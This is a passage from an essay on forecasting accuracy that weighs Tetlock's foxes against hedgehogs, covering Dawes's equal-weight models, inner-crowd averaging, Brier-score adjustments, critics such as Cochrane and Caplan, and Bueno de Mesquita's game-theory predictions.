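In Dawes's comparisons, equal weights predicted better than the average judge every time, and better than regression in three of the four cases where he had results for both. Exact weights matter less than one might expect. If *X* and *Y* are two uncorrelated cues with the same spread, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. Regression can also give weight to chance patterns in a small sample. Dawes estimated that it needs 15 or 20 past cases per cue to beat equal weights.

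The arithmetic also shows why many weak cues can be worth more than one. Suppose there are *k* cues, each with a correlation of *r* with the outcome and *s* with each of the other cues. Their sum then predicts the outcome with this correlation:

*kr* ÷ √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*s*)

A single cue that correlates 0.2 with the outcome is nearly useless. Ten such cues combined correlate 0.63 with the outcome if they are unrelated to each other, but only 0.33 if they correlate 0.3 with one another. A fox therefore gains much less from ten sources that rely on the same few facts, just as averaging helps less when errors are shared.

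Dawes gave a small example of two cues together predicting what neither predicted alone. Researchers at Oregon had 27 people record how often they and their partners made love and how often they argued, and rate how happy they were together. Neither count alone was a statistically significant predictor of happiness, but the number of times they made love minus the number of times they argued was, with a correlation of 0.40.

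Dawes's work is awkward for foxes in one respect, though. The judges in his table combined several cues in their heads, as a fox does, and were less accurate than a simple sum of the cues. In another study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and then rated how severe each case was. Their severity ratings didn't help predict how long the patients would live, but a regression on the features they had coded did. Dawes concluded that people are good at picking out what matters and bad at combining it. That supports a fox's habit of looking at many things, although a single good cue sometimes predicts better than many. It also suggests that foxes would do better to write the considerations down and add them up, and in Tetlock's study the statistical models did beat the foxes.

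### Asking oneself twice

In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested whether one person can get the benefit of a crowd. They asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess.

*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports a preregistered repeat of the experiment with 471 psychology students in Belgium. The average squared error was 589 for first guesses, 615 for second guesses and 541 for the average of the two. The effect is real but small, since the typical error, which is the square root of these figures, fell from about 24 percentage points for first guesses to about 23 for the average.

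Another 140 students made their second guess three weeks later. Vul and Pashler had found that such a delay roughly doubled the gain over the first guess, presumably because people had forgotten their first answer. In the Belgian experiment, the gain was almost the same as without the delay, 50 against 48. The averaging rule helps explain why. The errors imply that a student's two guesses typically differed by about 16 points when made in one session and about 19 points when made three weeks apart. The extra variety should have helped, but the delayed second guesses were also much worse than the first ones, which offset the benefit.

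Other people are usually a better source of variety. Fiechter and Kornell showed 63 people a box of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds at a time and asked how many there were. According to the curves they fitted, averaging one person's guesses, however many, could remove only a little over a third of the squared error of a single guess, while averaging different people's guesses could remove about two-thirds. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* also reports that asking someone else works better than asking oneself again.

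Fiechter and Kornell then gave a new group of 62 people a dozen practice rounds with the right answers. Squared errors on first guesses fell to about a fifth of what they had been. Averaging across people still helped, but averaging one's own guesses no longer did, because the trained participants gave nearly the same answer every time. If political experts are similar, a fox who thinks the question over again won't improve the forecast without approaching it in a different way.

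Even deliberately taking a different view does not always help. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* had participants make a second guess from the point of view of someone who disagreed with them. This made the average of their two guesses more accurate on the hardest questions, where first guesses tend to be far off, but not reliably on questions in general. The result gives moderate support to foxes, since Tetlock's questions were hard. However, all these experiments used quick guesses about quantities that were already known, and an expert on Iran estimating the chances of a coup has much more information to consider.

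### Doubting the answer

The other half of the case for foxes is about confidence. Tetlock and Gardner write that good forecasting requires thinking that is open-minded, careful, curious and, "above all", self-critical. In the Cato Unbound essay, they call humility the foundation of the fox's style and say it leads to better calibrated probabilities.

The expert from the earlier example, whose favored theory predicts a coup, will say 90% if she forgets the rival theory and 75% if she allows for it. Compared with 90%, the lower forecast makes her Brier score about 0.05 worse if the coup happens and about 0.25 better if it doesn't. She therefore scores better on average with the lower forecast unless coups happen in more than 82.5% of such cases. Tetlock's experts were right less often than that when they were 90% sure.

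This kind of self-criticism did not come naturally even to foxes. Collins reports that when Tetlock broke the experts' forecasts into their parts, both foxes and hedgehogs had nearly always worked out the odds as though their own view of the world were correct, and few allowed for being wrong unless asked. Still, experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident, with a correlation of 0.37, according to a passage of Tetlock's book that Stafforini reproduces in *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*.

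Caution alone would not have given the foxes better discrimination, so they must also have had better information or made better use of it.

Forecasters can also be too cautious. Suppose a coup seems to have a 50% chance, and two independent reports arrive, each of which alone would justify raising that to 70%. Together they justify about 84%. A fox who treated them as two opinions and averaged them would stay at 70%. Averaging is right for rival estimates of the same thing, but separate pieces of evidence that point the same way should make a forecaster more confident than any one of them would.

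### The charge of muddle

In a reply to Gardner and Tetlock in Cato Unbound, the economist John Cochrane argued that people who mix economics with political, sociological, psychological and Marxist perspectives end up "hopelessly muddled". He thought that the detail in a policy debate quickly becomes overwhelming, and that the only hope is to hold on to a simple picture and a few basic principles.

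In their response in Cato Unbound, Gardner and Tetlock conceded that an unfriendly observer could call foxes "confused, indecisive, and unprincipled", just as one could call hedgehogs simpleminded and overconfident, and that history has good examples of both. But they argued that examples are easy to find for either side, and that hedgehogs do badly when someone scores forecasts systematically.

That reply seems right about indecision. A forecaster who could never make up her mind would give every outcome much the same probability, so she would discriminate poorly between what happens and what doesn't. Tetlock's foxes did not have this problem. People can also act firmly on a moderate probability. A world-class poker player told Tetlock that the best players differ from amateurs in knowing a 60/40 bet from a 40/60 one. A player who knows she has a 60/40 bet can put a lot of money on it while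 expecting to lose four times in ten.

The charge that foxes will follow any consideration is stronger, since vivid scenarios did mislead them. Dawes's arithmetic shows roughly how much accuracy irrelevant considerations can take away. Ten unrelated cues that each have a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome have a combined correlation of 0.63. If a forecaster adds ten more that have nothing to do with the outcome and gives them equal weight, the figure falls to 0.45.

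## The case for hedgehogs

Hedgehogs are partly protected from irrelevant considerations because they can ignore whatever their one theory leaves out. In one of his scenario exercises, Tetlock asked experts whether Quebec would leave Canada, around the time of a referendum on separation. Collins reports that when Tetlock split the question into combinations of election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of ill feeling, the experts' probabilities rose from a total of 100% to an average total of 158%, and the foxes' rose to 209%. After scaling their numbers back to 100%, the foxes forecast no better than the hedgehogs.

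Hedgehogs matched foxes here only after the exercise had confused the foxes, so this defense is weak. Other defenders of hedgehogs accept Tetlock's scores but object to the questions he asked or to how he counted the errors.

### Forecasting events and forecasting effects

Cochrane's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) argues that we should expect economists to fail at the kind of forecasting Tetlock tested. If people knew that the stock market would rise tomorrow, they would buy today and push prices up until nobody could tell which way they would move next. Likewise, depositors who knew that a bank run was coming tomorrow would withdraw their money today, causing the run today. An economist who failed to predict a crash may therefore still understand crashes well.

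Cochrane distinguishes unconditional forecasts, such as whether unemployment will fall next quarter, from conditional ones, such as how much a trillion-dollar stimulus would add to national income. Correlations are good enough for unconditional forecasts. For example, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates gives useful warning of recessions. But a government could not prevent a recession by changing the gap, because the gap does not cause recessions. To predict a policy's effect, an economist has to know what causes what, and Cochrane thinks a few simple principles work best for that. He concedes that economists know the direction of most effects better than their size, and that large models of how the economy works predict events no better than simple correlations.

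Someone can understand a policy and still forecast badly. Suppose that a tax cut always adds one percentage point to growth that year, that governments cut taxes in half of all years, and that everything else moves growth up or down with a standard deviation of two points. An economist who knows the exact effect and when the cuts will come can explain only about 6% of the variation in growth. She would do poorly in a study like Tetlock's, even though she could tell a finance minister exactly how much a tax cut would add to growth.

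Cochrane's best example is Milton Friedman. In 1968 Friedman correctly told the American Economic Association that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would lead to stagflation, in which prices rise quickly while the economy stagnates. He used simple logic from one theory and ignored the big computer models of the time.

Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound that the idea is worth testing but very hard to test. Suppose an expert predicts that a policy will have a certain result. The government adopts something close to the policy, the result does not follow, and the expert says the government never really tried it. Tetlock had heard this excuse from the experts he studied.

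They also gave two reasons to doubt that hedgehogs would do better on conditional forecasts. Experts seem to predict the usual conditions, which are changes of policy or regime, about as well as they predict the outcomes. People also become less accurate as the combinations of events they judge become more complicated. They may think that a dam collapse causing mass drowning in California is more likely than mass drowning there from any cause, although it can't be.

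Neither reason fully addresses Cochrane's point. An economist may have no idea whether Congress will pass a stimulus and still know what effect it would have. The mistake about the dam is in judging how likely it is that the dam will collapse and people will drown, whereas a conditional forecast would estimate how likely people are to drown if the dam collapses.

The difficulty of scoring is a better reply, though the economist Robin Hanson suggested a partial solution in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011). Researchers can collect conditional forecasts and score only those whose conditions come true. If a quarter of the conditions came true, researchers would need 112,000 forecasts to get as many usable ones as Tetlock's 28,000. Hanson asked whether Cochrane would volunteer for such a study, and found it "a bit suspicious" that he had shown no interest in helping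 to design one.

Even that study would leave out half of what Cochrane cares about. Researchers can observe growth after a stimulus, but not what growth would have been in the same year without it. In the tax example, they would need about 32 years with a cut and 32 without for the one-point difference to reach twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling an effect from chance. They would also have to assume that governments cut taxes at random, but a weak economy may be the reason for the cut.

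Cochrane's argument explains why experts in general made poor forecasts much better than it explains why hedgehogs did worse than foxes. Experts who believed that events were unpredictable could have given each outcome a similar probability and scored about as well as chance, but Tetlock's hedgehogs made confident forecasts and scored worse than chance. They also do not much resemble Cochrane's ideal. He writes that good hedgehogs are not know-it-alls, and notes that Friedman issued no quarterly inflation forecasts and opposed the Federal Reserve's attempts to fine-tune the economy. Friedman had a hedgehog's theory but was somewhat foxlike in his modesty about detail. Cochrane also picked him knowing how the 1970s had turned out, which nobody choosing among confident economists in 1968 could have known.

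### Calling the rare disasters

Gardner and Tetlock thought another defense more plausible. Hedgehogs make bold forecasts, so when something dramatic happens, a hedgehog has usually predicted it. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarizing a talk by Tetlock, credits hedgehogs with predicting the civil war in Yugoslavia, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. It also lists some of their false alarms, including a global depression and nuclear attacks by developing nations.

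Whether the successes are worth the false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose two forecasters look at the same 100 cases, five of which end in disaster.

| | Bold forecaster | Cautious forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms raised | 30 | 5 |
| Disasters caught | 4 | 2 |
| Disasters missed | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 26 | 3 |

The bold forecaster misses two fewer disasters and raises 23 more false alarms. Listening to her is better only if a missed disaster does more than 11.5 times (23 ÷ 2) as much harm as a false alarm. That could easily be true for a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town before a flood, but it is less likely for an investor who sells everything at each warning of a crash. Gardner and Tetlock accept that the choice is a value judgment.

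However, the mayor does not necessarily need a hedgehog. Suppose the cautious forecaster's five alarms are all among the bold forecaster's thirty. Two of the other 25 alarms (8%) are then followed by disasters. A well-calibrated fox could give each of those 25 cases an 8% chance without calling any of them an alarm. The mayor could evacuate whenever the forecast reached 8% and catch the same four disasters as the bold forecaster, while the investor waited for a higher probability. Cochrane similarly recommends insuring against events according to how painful they would be as well as how likely they are.

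This works only if the fox can tell the 25 doubtful cases from the 70 safer ones. Foxes did discriminate better than hedgehogs in Tetlock's study as a whole, but that is weaker evidence about the rarest events, because any study will contain only a few of them. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs tended to be wrong more often than right when they were boldest.

Tschoegl and Armstrong see a different use for hedgehogs in showing people the range of things that might happen. Tschoegl spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for Swiss Bank Corporation. His clients were fund managers who could not talk to every forecaster, so they wanted to learn the average view and the spread of views from as few people as possible. His rule of thumb summarizing their approach is to talk to four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, then calculate the mean and standard deviation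 of the six forecasts.

Suppose the foxes expect growth of 1.5%, 2%, 2% and 2.5%, and the hedgehogs expect −2% and 6%. The mean is 2% with or without the hedgehogs, but including them raises the standard deviation from about 0.4 points to 2.3. A manager who talked only to the foxes might not plan for a recession.

These clients already had foxes, so a hedgehog who moved toward the consensus would be no use to them. Hedgehogs also need to believe what they argue. Tschoegl and Armstrong cite experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, in which people who argued for their real opinions were better than devil's advocates at getting others to think about opposing views. In Tschoegl's experience, clients often asked whether a forecast was the bank's opinion or his own.

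This justifies listening to several hedgehogs, but not believing any one of them. The wider range may also be wrong, because anyone who always includes an extreme optimist and an extreme pessimist will get a wide range even in calm years.

### Changing the scoring rules

Tetlock gave the hedgehogs' objections a chapter of his book, "The Hedgehogs Strike Back". He adjusted the scores in several ways that might have helped them, and LeCompte describes the results:

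| Adjustment | Effect | Gap between foxes and hedgehogs |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the questions | Helped both groups | Remained |
| Extra credit for bold calls that came true | Did not make up for the hedgehogs' bold misses | Remained under any reasonable scheme |
| Allowance for errors in one direction | Hedgehogs had erred in both directions | Remained |
| Disputes about what had happened | Both groups raised them about equally often | Remained |
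| Partial credit for near misses | Helped hedgehogs more | Closed only with implausibly large credit |

The argument for adjusting scores for difficulty is that an expert on a volatile country faces harder questions than an expert on a stable one. Always forecasting the base rate earns a Brier score of 0.25 if events happen half the time and 0.09 if they happen one time in ten, so a score of 0.15 is good in the first case and poor in the second. One remedy is to compare each expert's score with the base-rate score on the same questions. But foxes answered hard questions too, so they also gained from the adjustment.

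Extra credit for bold calls can reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose that when hedgehogs call an event certain, it happens 40% of the time. Their average Brier score on those forecasts is 0.60 (lower is better), but they would have scored 0.24 by saying 40%. To make up the difference, each success would need a bonus of 0.90, nearly the whole range of the score. With a bonus that large, anyone who thought an event had more than a 40% chance would get the best expected score by calling it certain, so the scores would no longer reflect what forecasters believed.

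Tetlock made the allowance for errors in one direction to try to be fair to experts who said they had made "the right mistake". Someone who overestimates a military threat, for example, may reasonably think that underestimating it would have been worse, so Tetlock could forgive part of the overestimate. But forgiving exaggerated fears does not help the hedgehogs who were too optimistic.

Partial credit for near misses came closest to closing the hedgehogs' accuracy gap with the foxes, simply because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse. Suppose a hedgehog gives a coup a 90% chance, a fox gives it 60%, and it fails. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.81 and 0.36. If Tetlock counted the failed coup as 30% of a coup, the scores would improve to 0.36 and 0.09, and the gap would narrow from 0.45 to 0.27. To close it completely, he would have to count the failed coup as 75% of a coup.

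### Almost right, or merely early

LeCompte counted seven ways that experts defended their failed forecasts. Some said the test was unfair because the conditions for the forecast were never met, or that an unlikely outside shock had upset everything. Others said the event had nearly happened, or that it would happen later. The remaining defenses were that politics is hopelessly unpredictable, that the mistake was the right one to make, and that the forecaster had been unlucky. Collins found it amusing that experts who began by thinking they were good forecasters ended up sounding like radical skeptics about forecasting.

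Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs usually belong to political or theoretical movements, whose supporters help them come up with excuses.

Any of these excuses may be true, and hedgehogs are right that a theory can be good even when a forecast based on it fails. In the earlier example, an expert's confidence in her theory should have fallen from 75% to 30% when the coup it predicted did not come. But suppose the plotters had all died in a plane crash the day before. This would have prevented a coup whichever theory was right, so she would have learned nothing about the theories and could reasonably have stayed at 75%.

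By the same reasoning, she should take no credit for a coup that happened by accident. Tetlock's hedgehogs do not seem to have held themselves to this standard, since they revised their beliefs much more after successes than after failures.

Tetlock (1998) found a similar imbalance in how experts thought about near misses. In one study, experts with a strong preference for closure and simplicity tended to deny that history had nearly taken a different course when admitting it would have undermined their explanation of the past. In another, experts of the same type readily agreed that events had nearly gone differently when this saved one of their own forecasts. Collins adds that almost nobody made this excuse for a rival. Hedgehogs were also more likely than foxes to see the distant past as inevitable and the recent past, when they had been making forecasts, as full of accidents.

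The excuse of being early is weak because it is hard to refute. If a government has a 5% chance of falling in any year, it has a 23% chance of falling within five years and a 64% chance within twenty. An expert who predicts its fall within five years and then keeps asking for more time will probably be right eventually, even if he knows nothing special about the country.

Some hedgehogs argued more broadly that Tetlock's questions covered too short a period, because certain trends are irreversible and will shape the world in the long run whatever happens in a particular year. Collins answers that the hedgehogs believed in many different trends, so only a few hedgehogs could be right. A longer study might have vindicated one or two of them, but it would also have given the others time to make more errors.

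### Were the questions too hard?

Caplan objects on behalf of experts in general. He reviewed the book for the journal Critical Review in 2007 and summarized his argument in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, writing that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock had deliberately left out easy questions, which he called dumb.

A reader commenting on an earlier post of Caplan's at Econlib (2005) compared the hard questions to betting on American football. When a championship team plays a weak one, people bet on whether the favorite will win by more than a set margin, which is much harder to predict than which team will win.

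The choice of questions can make a large difference to accuracy scores. Suppose an expert answers 100 hard questions, each with three possible outcomes, and does no better than chance, with an average squared error of 0.22. She then answers 100 easy questions almost perfectly. Her average error over all 200 falls to 0.11, half what chance would give, though she is no better at forecasting the hard questions.

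Simple extrapolation would also do better on easy questions, because in most of them things stay much as they are. Collins accepts Caplan's point about random guessing but thinks experts should have to beat simple extrapolation, and they did not. Hedgehogs would probably still be less accurate than foxes if easy questions were included, since they might expect too much change on those as well.

Caplan is more persuasive about the public. The book's only major comparison with laypeople used the Berkeley undergraduates, an elite group by most standards, who did worse than random guessing. Caplan worried that demagogues would use the book to argue that experts know nothing. In 2005 he had imagined cranks demanding equal time for intelligent design and protectionism, and he thought the real lesson was that experts would be more credible if they stopped overreaching. Tetlock has since written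 that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly his experts had done.

Collins suggests another partial excuse. The experts were answering a survey with little at stake, so they probably answered many questions without much thought, and they are unlikely to have built a model for each one. But as he says, they should have had some models ready in their own fields, and hedgehogs did worse there than elsewhere.

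### What experts are for

In 2010, Critical Review published a symposium to mark the book's fifth anniversary. Some contributors pointed out that, besides making predictions, experts explain events, diagnose problems and practice skills, and that Tetlock's forecasting questions could not show whether hedgehogs are at a disadvantage in those tasks. A historian may explain very well why the First World War began without knowing when the next war will start. The critics also thought that Tetlock had undervalued what experts know about public policy. They argued that experts broadly agree on many issues and have reliable advice to give, but that politicians ignore this agreement and seize on the most extreme opinions.

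Much of that advice still depends on predictions. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia expects certain drugs to work, and an economist who recommends lower tariffs expects prices to fall. If they are wrong, their advice is bad however well they explain it. But these predictions are about the effects of an action, so, for the reasons Cochrane gave, we can learn little about their accuracy from Tetlock's scores.

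Experts may also care about something other than accuracy, such as influencing policy or getting quoted. Collins considers this a better defense of hedgehogs than most, because audiences may listen only to confident people. But it does not explain hedgehogs' scores, since according to LeCompte, wanting to make an impression had no apparent connection with being a hedgehog or with forecasting badly.

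In *Judging Judgment* (2010), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argued that Tetlock had chosen experts for how many facts they knew about a subject rather than for their command of theory and methods. As a result, he argued, Tetlock had barely tested forecasting from general laws of political behavior.

Tetlock had already replied in his book to the charge that he recruited the wrong people. His hedgehogs held many different ideologies, and the other characteristics he checked did not account for the results. In 2011 he and Gardner told Cochrane that the book or the symposium had already considered each of his defenses of hedgehogs. They said they saw at least potential merit in all of them and wanted them tested.

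The variety of ideologies makes it unlikely that Tetlock's results only reflect one bad school of thought. It is a weaker reply to Bueno de Mesquita, because the experts relied on their own unaided judgment. Someone who estimates intuitively from one big idea may forecast quite differently from someone who works out the idea's implications in a formal model.

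## The case for combining them: many sources, one explicit model

Bueno de Mesquita's method uses both styles. In Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing*, he writes that he acts like a fox when he gathers information from many different experts, and like a hedgehog when he feeds it into a single model. The model comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The experts describe the people involved rather than forecasting the outcome, and the model predicts what those people will do.

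### How the model works

The analyst starts with an issue that allows compromise and places the possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100. Experts then answer five questions: who wants to influence the decision, what outcome each player currently advocates, how much attention each pays to the issue, how flexible each is, and how much influence each could exert.

Take an invented dispute over a fuel subsidy, where 0 means abolishing it and 100 means keeping it in full.

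| Player | Position | Influence | Attention | Weight (influence × attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance ministry | 10 | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| President | 50 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Transport unions | 100 | 40 | 100% | 40 |

The simplest prediction is the weighted average of the three positions, which is about 49. The game theory is meant to improve on it. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes a version in which every player deals with every other player in turn. One makes a proposal, and the other can accept it, make a counteroffer or try to force the first to give in. Players do not know whether a rival would rather fight than compromise, or whether it would resist pressure. They start with even odds on both and revise them using Bayes' theorem.

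A player's chance of winning a fight depends on its allies. The president is 40 points from the ministry and 50 from the unions, so she slightly prefers the ministry. Suppose each player's support equals its weight times the difference between its distances from the two sides. The ministry then has 54 × 90 + 50 × 10 = 5,360 in support and the unions have 40 × 90 = 3,600, so the ministry has a 60% chance of winning. The outcome would be 10 if the ministry won and 100 if the unions won, which makes the average result 46. Both sides also lose something by fighting, so they may prefer to settle near 46. The real model measures preferences in a more complicated way that takes flexibility into account.

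After each round, players move to a weighted average of the credible proposals they have received, and their influence, attention and flexibility change too. The game stops when another round would leave the players worse off overall. The prediction is a weighted average of the credible proposals at that point, smoothed over neighboring rounds. Bueno de Mesquita also reruns the model with slightly different inputs to get a range of likely outcomes.

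He designed the model for bargaining under the threat of coercion. He does not expect it to predict results that depend purely on market forces, so it would not have suited Tetlock's questions about economic growth.

### What lies behind the 90%

Bueno de Mesquita says that methods like his are right about 90% of the time. Much of the evidence comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst who tested an older version that did not use flexibility. Bueno de Mesquita (2011) reports in *Applications of Game Theory in Support of Intelligence Analysis* that Feder ran more than 1,200 tests at the agency. Feder says in a Hoover Institution article that the forecasts were made before the events.

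Bueno de Mesquita concedes that it is less clear what counted as being right, because most of the published assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy. In a 1995 study, Feder found that the government analysts who supplied the model's data also got the direction right about 90% of the time. The model was more precise. It hit what Feder called the bull's eye about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts. When the model and the analysts disagreed, the model proved right.

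Tetlock reviewed Bueno de Mesquita's *The Predictioneer's Game* and two other books in *Reading tarot on K Street* (2009). He wrote that one of the three had shaken his deep skepticism of hedgehogs, and he seems to have meant Bueno de Mesquita's. He called Bueno de Mesquita's record impressive, but pointed out that a 90% hit rate is no great achievement for someone predicting that it will not rain in Phoenix.

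Bueno de Mesquita answered with a list of questions that the model had addressed, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the Soviet coup would succeed. These questions were not easy, but a hit rate is much less informative than a Brier score because it does not show how confident each forecast was or how well a simple rule would have done on the same questions.

Tetlock also objected that the model might not improve on the analysts' predictions any more than averaging them would. Suppose that three analysts predict outcomes of 38, 54 and 70, that the true outcome is 52, and that any prediction within five points is a bull's eye. Only one analyst gets a bull's eye, but the average of the three predictions, 54, is also a bull's eye. If analysts often err on both sides of the truth like this, averaging could double their rate of bull's eyes without any game theory.

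Bueno de Mesquita's most striking forecast came from a related theory about how leaders keep power. In May 2010, he told an investment group that Hosni Mubarak's regime in Egypt faced replacement within a year, especially by the Muslim Brotherhood. Mubarak fell the following February, though the Brotherhood did not win the presidency until 2012. The forecast was bold and mostly correct, but he singled it out after the outcome was known.

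### The contest that critics asked for

In their Cato Unbound reply, Gardner and Tetlock asked for a competition under a neutral referee who would set the scoring rules in advance and publish all the data. They wanted to know which steps of the method added accuracy, and above all whether the method could beat the average forecast of the experts it relied on. This comparison would isolate the value of the game theory, because both forecasts would draw on the same people. It would also take little extra work, since the analyst would only need to ask each expert for a prediction after the usual five questions.

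Hanson wanted contests that a wide range of foxes could enter, and complained in Cato Unbound that, as far as he knew, Bueno de Mesquita had not entered one. Bueno de Mesquita replied there, in *The Tests Are Underway* (2011), that he had won a 2003 competition organized by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon. The competition had applied about six quantitative methods to the same questions about al Qaeda's tactics and targets over two years. He had also given Tetlock dozens of his students' studies to evaluate, and had made his software free for academic use.

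Hanson praised this openness but kept to his point in Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net*. He wrote that the six methods were probably all hedgehog approaches, and that forecasts in journals cannot replace a contest unless foxes know in time which questions to answer. He was right, because beating five other formal methods does not show that a method would beat a group of well-informed generalists.

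The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, was about to start a forecasting tournament that could provide an impartial test. In Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita offered to take part, but he did not know whether the questions would suit him. His model can handle yes-or-no questions, but he finds them uninteresting because they leave no room for compromise.

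IARPA's questions that autumn included whether certain countries would leave the euro and whether North Korea would return to arms talks. Five teams entered. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the first year. It beat the benchmarks by 60%, according to Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting*. The tournament gave foxes the open contest that Hanson had wanted. However, the teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining people's probabilities, so the tournament did not test a game-theoretic model against the average of its own experts.

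IARPA later ran a competition for systems that combine people and models, but it required the models to run automatically, which left little room for a model that depends on interviewing experts about each case. No one seems to have made the comparison that Gardner and Tetlock asked for yet.

### Does the game improve on its inputs?

Bueno de Mesquita has compared his models with a different baseline, the weighted average of the players' positions, which was 49 in the subsidy example. This baseline averages what the players want rather than what experts predict, but the comparison still shows whether working through the game adds anything to its inputs.

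The data come from decisions in the European Union. Achen (2009) compared many models of these decisions in *Evaluating political decision-making models*. Bueno de Mesquita reports that Achen found the weighted average did at least as well as any of them. Bueno de Mesquita then tested his newer model on the same data and on nine further issues. The table gives average errors on the 100-point scale, with all players given equal influence.

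| Issues | Newer model | Older model | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with data on flexibility | 8.9 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| The same 9, with everyone's flexibility set to 50 | 22.2 | – | 11.8 |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
| 111 new issues | 23.4 | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| All 162 in the main collection | 22.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 |

The older model, the one with the 90% record at the CIA, did much worse than the simple average on every set. The newer model did better than the simple average on the nine issues for which it had all its inputs, but when Bueno de Mesquita removed the information on flexibility, its mean error was almost twice the simple average's. Across all 162 issues, its mean error was about the same as the simple average's. Its median error was somewhat lower, 12.7 against 14.4, but a few very bad misses raised its mean.

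Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is an unfair setting for his models because its members cooperate and trade votes over many years. He also had no flexibility data for the 162 issues. Both points are reasonable, and the newer model did relatively better on the 37 issues where he expected harder bargaining. But the clearest win rests on nine decisions, and he knew their outcomes when he ran the tests.

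In another test, Bueno de Mesquita used 1980 data to predict how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. He compared the model with a forecast of no change, again on a 100-point scale. In the 1980s, the model's average error was 16 points, against 8 for no change. It then beat the no-change forecast, with average errors of 20 points against 26 in the 1990s and 19 against 29 from 2001. He explained the poor start by saying that the model had got ahead of the world. Tetlock's hedgehogs often made a similar excuse, that they were early. The later results are better evidence for the model, but he built it after the Cold War had ended, and many forecasts of change would have beaten a forecast of no change in those decades.

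### A theory in the head and a model on paper

Tetlock's hedgehogs also relied on one big idea, but they applied it in their heads. Writing the idea down as a model makes it harder to apply inconsistently. Anyone who enters the same facts gets the same answer, and the expert cannot quietly give a fact more weight because it suits him. If a forecast fails, critics can look up what the model predicted, so the expert has less room to reinterpret the theory afterwards.

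A written theory can still leave room for interpretation. Tetlock gave the example of a Financial Times contest in which readers chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average choice won. If people choose at random, the average is 50 and the best answer is about 33. If everyone works that out, the best answer is about 22, and so on down to zero, which is the game-theoretic solution. The winning number was about 18.

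Bueno de Mesquita replied that readers wanted to win the prize rather than solve the puzzle, and would have spread out their answers to avoid ties. He calculated that if they had chosen evenly among the first four or five steps of the reasoning, the average would have been about 20 or 17, close to the winning number. But he picked the number of steps after seeing the result. Three steps would have given about 23, and ten steps about 10. People who use a model therefore have to make their forecasts before the result is known, just as experts do.

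A model can also be explicit without being fitted to data. Bueno de Mesquita derives his formulas from theory and adds some rules that he calls arbitrary, such as those for ending the game. The statistical models that beat Tetlock's experts used hardly any theory, so their success is good evidence for fitting equations to past records but little evidence for game theory. Bueno de Mesquita argues that statistical models do badly when old patterns break down, but that a theory of people's incentives can still work. That may be true, but only if the theory describes those incentives correctly, and the claim is hard to check because major breaks with the past are rare.

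### Deciding on one good reason

Fitted models also need many past cases, as Dawes pointed out. A regression with nine cues and a constant can normally fit ten past cases perfectly, even if the cues are meaningless. In 1996, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein studied a rule they called "take the best", which needs much less information.

The rule is for choosing between two options, for example when judging which of two German cities has more people. Someone who has heard of only one of them picks that one. Otherwise, she goes through a list of cues, starting with the most reliable, meaning the one that has most often pointed to the right answer when the two options differed on it. If one city is the national capital, she chooses it. If neither is, she moves on to another cue, such as whether only one has a team in the top football league. She decides on the first cue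 that separates the cities and ignores the rest.

Take the best loses no accuracy when each cue outweighs all the later ones combined. Suppose the right weights for three yes-or-no cues are 4, 2 and 1. Since 2 + 1 is less than 4, the second and third cues can never outweigh the first, so take the best always makes the same choice as weighing all three. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the second and third cues together can outweigh the first, and take the best will sometimes choose wrongly.

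The take-the-best rule can also predict better than regression when data are scarce, because it only has to rank the cues, while regression has to estimate how much each one matters. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the two in 1999 on 20 data sets. On the cases used to fit them, regression made the correct choice 77% of the time and take the best 75%. On new cases, take the best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

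Deciding on a single cue can therefore be reasonable, but it works badly when there are many independent cues of similar strength, which is when adding up weak cues helps most. The take-the-best heuristic also differs from the way Tetlock's hedgehogs thought, because it moves to another cue when the best one doesn't distinguish between the options, and its record on past cases gives a realistic level of confidence.

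### People and statistical models together

IARPA's later contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether people and statistical models forecast better together. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) describe their system, SAGE, in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*. It covered 398 questions over eight months in 2019, including one about the price of gasoline in Nairobi.

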